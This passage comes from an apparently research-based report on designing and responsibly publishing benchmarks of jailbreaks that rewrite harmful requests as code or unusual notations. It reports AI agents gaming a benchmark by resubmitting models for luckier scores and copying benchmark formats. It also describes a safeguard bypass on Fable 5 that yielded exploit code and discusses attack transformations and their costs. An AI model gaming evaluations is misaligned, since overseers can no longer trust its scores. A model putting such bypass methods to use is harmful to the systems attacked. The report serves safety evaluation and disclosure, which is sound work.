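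The hidden benchmark had to test the same failure with different material. For jailbreaks, the agents worked against HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, and the hidden test used StrongREJECT with a family of jailbreaks they had not worked on. For prompt injection, where instructions hidden in data are meant to take control of a model, the hidden test moved from text to tool use. The agents' highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems.

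When the agents worked on only one benchmark, by contrast, the improvement didn't generalise. This suggests that a benchmark with a single public form would encourage narrow fixes, though the experiment did not compare prose with code. Several public forms and at least one hidden form would be safer. Scoring can also discourage narrow fixes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combined the improvements with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

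Their split needs two changes to work as a test of form. The jailbreak test changed the grading method along with the attacks, so either could explain a difference between public and hidden scores. A held-out form should use the same requests and scoring standard as the public forms. They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, and relied on a separate audit for the final test. A hidden form becomes a little more like a public one each time a developer uses it to choose between models.

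The study also shows how people or agents might game such a benchmark. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, and in 10 it had created training data that copied a benchmark's format. Repeated runs guard against resubmission, and held-out forms guard against copied formats. The held-out items also have to be kept secret. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a testing programme that uses data developers can't access.

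Safety training can make a model worse in ways that a small test misses. The agents' fix for jailbreaks lowered the model's score on a 200-prompt instruction-following test by about 10 to 12 points, but the fix still passed the study's check because a drop of that size was within the margin of error. The harmless cells of a benchmark need enough requests to detect a loss like this. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the format gap by making the model worse at code in general, and the benchmark would miss it.

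### What a score can claim

Even with held-out forms, any overall score faces the basic objection that a tester's choice of six forms isn't a random sample of the ways to write a request. There is no complete list to sample from, because new notations appear and people can invent their own. Zhou and colleagues accept that this objection applies to their own five versions.

In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because they account for the uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the publication, notes that two models can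 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A tester can reasonably generalize from the tested requests to a wider population if they define that population, for example as requests that break a stated policy on fraud. The forms have no such defined population, and no formula can supply one. The tester can report a gap for each named form, with an interval that allows for the choice of requests, but should not present the average over six forms as the model's safety in code generally.

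One response is to define the population by ordinary use, such as the programming languages and data formats that people send to a product. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar for topics, multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind of request is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones, and hateful requests were also more common, so the estimated exposure for them was about seven times as high. This method overstates the risk because it treats every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. Comparable data for coded requests may exist only inside companies. A benchmark based on ordinary use would also describe ordinary users better than attackers, who can look for the form in which the model is weakest.

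The lack of a population matters less for claims that a model fails. If 25% of the requests succeed in either prose or code, testing more forms can't lower that combined rate. Judge errors aside, it is therefore a minimum for that set of requests and that number of attempts. But even if the rate is low, an untested form might work. Held-out forms make a low rate more convincing but don't rule that out.

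The wording of results should reflect these limits. Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "observed frequency" instead of "probability". A tester could write that the model gave unsafe answers to 20% of these requests in this notation, but not that an attacker who uses code has a 20% chance of success.

### What to report

Standards for this kind of report are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless they recorded the results in great detail. For a benchmark of instruction-centric attacks, a report would need at least:

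- the results in all four cells for each form, with refusals and misunderstandings counted separately
- the number of harmful requests that failed only in prose, only in the changed form, in both and in neither
- the format gap with its confidence interval, both for all requests and for those the model understood, and how the tester checked understanding
- the union, next to the result of sending the prose version the same number of times
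- how many rewritten requests kept their intent, who checked them and how many pairs the tester removed
- the length of the prompts in each form, the limit on the length of answers and whether the prompts allowed the model to decline
- the judge's error rates for each form, with the number of human labels behind them
- the exact model, its settings, the number of runs and any filters around it
- separate results for public and held-out forms, and for topics where a program is more useful than prose
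- the forms and risks that the benchmark leaves out, which only 34% of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues state explicitly

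## How to publish such a benchmark without publishing a method

A benchmark team can publish its design, its scores and its judge's error rates without helping anyone attack a model. The test material is harder to publish safely, because other researchers need it to check the results, but some of it would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Why a form is riskier to publish than a question

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A list of harmful questions is usually a small hazard, because someone who wants to commit fraud already knows what to ask and lacks only a model that will answer. A working rule for rewriting requests could be a larger one, because it could get a model to answer and might work for any request a person can put into words, including those the benchmark never included.

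Detailed scores add to the risk. If a team tests ten forms of attack on one model and publishes the result for each, an attacker can see which ones worked without trying them all.

The test material has three parts, and a team can decide separately whether to release each one.

| Part | What an attacker could gain | What other researchers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Little, unless they contain specialist knowledge | Whether the requests are really harmful |
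| Transformations (the rules or prompts that change the form) | A method that works on other requests | Whether the rewriting changed the meaning, and whether newer models still fail |
| Outputs | Finished harmful content, and proof that the method works | Whether the judge labelled the responses correctly |

A published transformation is worth more to an attacker when finding one independently would cost more, so publishing a working one becomes more hazardous as safeguards improve. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI could find a universal attack on Grok 4.5 for about $58, but finding one on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200. Publishing a transformation that worked on Grok would therefore save an attacker very little, but publishing one that worked on Fable could save a great deal.

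### What existing projects released

Banerjee and colleagues put the TechHazardQA questions on a code-sharing site. Their paper, which opens with a content warning, includes the prompts for both kinds of answer and several sample responses. This openness had scientific value because readers can see that the two prompts differ in more than the form of the answer, and that some of the "harmful" programs are empty outlines. The prompts probably gave attackers little help, since asking for a program is an obvious idea. The harmful sample answers are harder to justify, because a harmless question could have illustrated the format.

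Zhou and colleagues took their requests from existing public lists, so they added no new harmful aims. They released the rewritten prompts, their code, a label for every response, and a subset prepared for human checking. They argue that the rewriting adds no harmful capability because it mostly relies on general tools such as machine translation. This argument is convincing for translation, which anyone can do on a free website, but it would not extend to an effective notation that a team had invented. Others can use the labels to recompute every rate and statistical test, but they need the text of a response to check whether its label is right.

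MLCommons was more guarded. It identified the attack techniques in one version of its jailbreak benchmark only by number, and later withheld individual models' results for each category of attack. But MLCommons (2026) also plans to build attack code that others can audit and use to regenerate the test items. That code would contain the transformations in their most convenient form. MLCommons can allow audits and still keep the techniques from the public if only vetted auditors receive the code.

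*Fortress*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has about 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts. They cover three areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; political violence and terrorism; and criminal and financial activity. Scale AI published 500 of the prompts and also uses a private set. It says the private set is meant to protect the scores from data contamination, which happens when test items end up in a model's training data. Keeping prompts private also stops attackers from copying them.

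Each Fortress prompt has a harmless counterpart and its own scoring rubric. Such rubrics can make a judge more reliable, but they may also be hazardous, because a rubric that lists everything a useful answer to a dangerous question must contain is itself a partial answer. A team should therefore review its rubrics as carefully as its outputs.

### Harmful answers in public repositories

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) examined 31 benchmarks, published between November 2022 and November 2024, on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Twenty-seven had a public repository for code and data. Two doctoral researchers tried to run the code in each repository within four hours, and the study kept the better of their two results.

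The paper reports that 39% of the repositories ran without modification and 6% included ethical considerations. These percentages match 12 and 2 of all 31 papers. Out of the 27 repositories, the same counts would be 44% and 7%. Thirteen of the papers are about hallucination, and their repositories may contain little that needs a warning, but none of the six prompt-injection repositories had any ethical guidance.

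JailbreakBench is the clearest case of exposed harmful content. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses to jailbreak attempts in one of its repositories, 940 of them marked as successful. These included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, stored as plain text under a permissive licence. The benchmark's paper discusses ethics, but the repositories had no warning or access controls. The responses came from older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so they may add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere today. A similar archive from current models could be far more dangerous.

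Chu and colleagues recommend prominent warnings and guidelines for responsible use. Warnings take almost no effort to add and would help someone who opened a benchmark file by accident, but they wouldn't stop anyone from copying it. Withholding the text of successful responses and publishing only their labels would do more to prevent misuse.

Their other findings weaken the usual argument for releasing everything, which is that others can then repeat the work. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems with conflicting or unspecified versions of it. The two testers fixed these problems in different ways, so two research groups could likewise claim to have used the same benchmark after running different software. Broken code hinders replication, but anyone can still read harmful text in the same folder.

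Researchers may also have a career incentive to release working code. Papers whose code ran without changes gathered citations faster than papers with no accessible code, though this is only a correlation, and better papers may simply have better code. In a survey of 42 safety researchers, most said they expected at least runnable code with a minimal example. A benchmark team could meet that expectation with a harmless example, such as a request for a pancake recipe. Including the request, its coded version, the response and the judge's label would show that the software works.

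### Ways to limit what a release gives away

Low-hazard stand-ins replace every harmful request with a harmless one. A team could train a model to refuse pancake recipes, much as Nikolić and colleagues did with maths and biology questions, then test whether it gives a recipe when the user asks for it written as a function. The team can then publish all the requests and answers, and a judge can check whether the answers are correct. Stand-ins are good for studying why form matters, but they are a poor way to rate a product because an artificial refusal may be weaker than a developer's own safety training and commercial filters don't screen for pancake recipes.

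Harmless examples also reveal the form of an attack. A reader who sees a pancake request in an effective new notation can write a harmful request in the same notation. The harmless counterparts in a benchmark raise the same problem, because publishing them in coded form reveals the transformation even if the team withholds the harmful coded requests.

With gated access, researchers apply for the material and agree to conditions on its use. People with a good reason to see it can then replicate the results. Someone has to judge the applications, though, and the process may favour well-known institutions over independent researchers. The team also can't recall a file once an approved user has leaked it.

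Another option is for a trusted host to keep the items private and run every test itself. Model developers then can't train on the items unless testing exposes them. Testing a commercial model over the internet can easily do so, because it sends each prompt to the developer's computers. The host therefore needs the developer to agree not to keep or train on the prompts, but may be unable to verify compliance.

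The host's finances matter too. Gray Swan (2026) runs private evaluations for AI developers and also publishes its own results under an open licence. The company says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These are sensible precautions for any company that rates potential customers, but outsiders still need a way to check a hidden test.

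Before testing starts, the host can publish a hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) of the file of test items. Changing the file would almost certainly change the hash, so auditors can later confirm that the host didn't swap the items after seeing the results. The host can also let independent reviewers inspect a random sample of the items while the rest stay hidden. If 20 of 400 matched pairs were faulty because the rewriting changed their meaning, a random sample of 60 pairs would include at least one faulty pair about 96% of the time.

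A team can also group its results into broad classes of form, such as "structured text" or "uncommon notation". This gives an attacker less guidance, but it can hide differences within a class. If a model gives unsafe answers to 4% of requests in one notation and 36% in another, the class average is 20%, which describes neither. A good compromise is to name familiar forms in public, group the unfamiliar ones, and give each developer the detailed results for its own models.

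Marker strings address contamination but have no effect on attackers. The team puts the same long random string in every file so that developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was probably trained on one of the files. Marker strings are easy to add, but they depend on developers' cooperation and fail when someone copies the questions without the marker.

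Replacing some of the pairs in each release limits the damage from both leaks and contamination. A team with 400 pairs could replace 100 each time, which leaves 300 for a direct comparison between consecutive releases. If a model does much better on the old pairs than on new ones of the same kind, it may have learned the old ones. However, people have to write and check new pairs for every release, and some may be easier or harder than those they replace.

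Teams often publish retired items so that others can check past scores. That is reasonable for ordinary requests, but a retired transformation may still work on any model whose developer hasn't fixed the problem. Teams should decide whether to release it based on whether developers have fixed the problem, rather than on the date.

### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

Supporters of openness can point to errors that researchers found only because the material was public. Chouldechova and colleagues, for instance, needed access to an earlier benchmark's "prohibited" prompts to show that most were borderline. Publishing attacks also gives developers specific attacks to defend against, and secrecy may do little to stop determined attackers, who share methods and can find new ones.

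FAR.AI's results give some support to both sides. It built its attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. The developers of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had evidently defended against these attacks, but the developers of Grok and Gemini had not, so publication doesn't ensure that every developer will fix its models. Some fixes also can't be enforced, since people can keep using an old copy of an open-weight model.

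AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. It also mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though FAR.AI found none. A newly published technique could therefore do harm even if a model does well against known ones.

The claim that attackers already know the forms is convincing for pseudocode, tables and common programming languages. Hiding these would make a benchmark harder to check while protecting almost nothing. The claim is much less convincing for an unfamiliar notation that works on a well-defended model, because publishing it would help people who could not have found it themselves.

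The public part of a benchmark of instruction-centric attacks can include the familiar attack forms, the less hazardous requests and a label for every response. A trusted host would keep the unfamiliar forms and the text of harmful answers private, and let auditors inspect samples of both. Outsiders would have to trust part of the score, but they could repeat the rest of the test themselves.

### Telling developers first

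Software security researchers who find a flaw often report it privately and give the developer time to fix it before they publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, also suits benchmarks. It is more complicated when an attack form works on many companies' models, because the team has to notify all of them and the slowest may delay publication. A fix for one notation may also fail on a similar one.

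An incident in June 2026 shows what a quick repair can involve. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

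The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. That side effect matters for instruction-centric attacks because a filter that tended to flag code in general would mostly inconvenience ordinary programmers.

### No agreed measure of severity

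The parties had no shared way to decide how serious the bypass was. Anthropic considers it minor because, it says, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the government's concern that a frontier model's offensive capabilities could reach the wrong hands and put national security at risk. These positions are compatible because a safeguard can fail without giving an attacker anything new.

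Anthropic has an interest in calling the incident minor, and there is little independent evidence. Techzine agrees with Anthropic's assessment in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admits it knows few of the details. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common rating system.

In the draft that Anthropic later published, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. On the last criterion, a public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A benchmark that publishes a transformation can therefore raise its severity without changing the technique.

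Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards reports of AI vulnerabilities, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of harmful subjects the technique can be adapted to, and F the average fidelity of the output. A form that worked on every company, model and subject with a fidelity of 0.8 would score 9.4 out of 10. Under Anthropic's draft, the same form would initially score zero if its answers offered nothing beyond existing tools, because scoring stops when there is no gain in capability. A team could therefore justify either publishing or withholding the form by choosing between the two scales.

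The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a scale for use across companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware) reports that this scale also treats the gain in capability as the most important factor. The draft is open for comments until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Both this draft and Anthropic's focus on cyberattacks, so neither would settle how to rate a form that elicits hate speech or fraud.

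Severity also changes over time. Anthropic's draft includes a hypothetical jailbreak that helps a model find a famous software flaw. It rates the jailbreak as serious in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and as zero today, when every scanner can. A transformation could instead become more severe if it still worked on a more capable model, because the answers it unlocked would be more useful. A team that considers a form safe to publish because current models give weak answers in it should remember that it can't withdraw the form when better models arrive.
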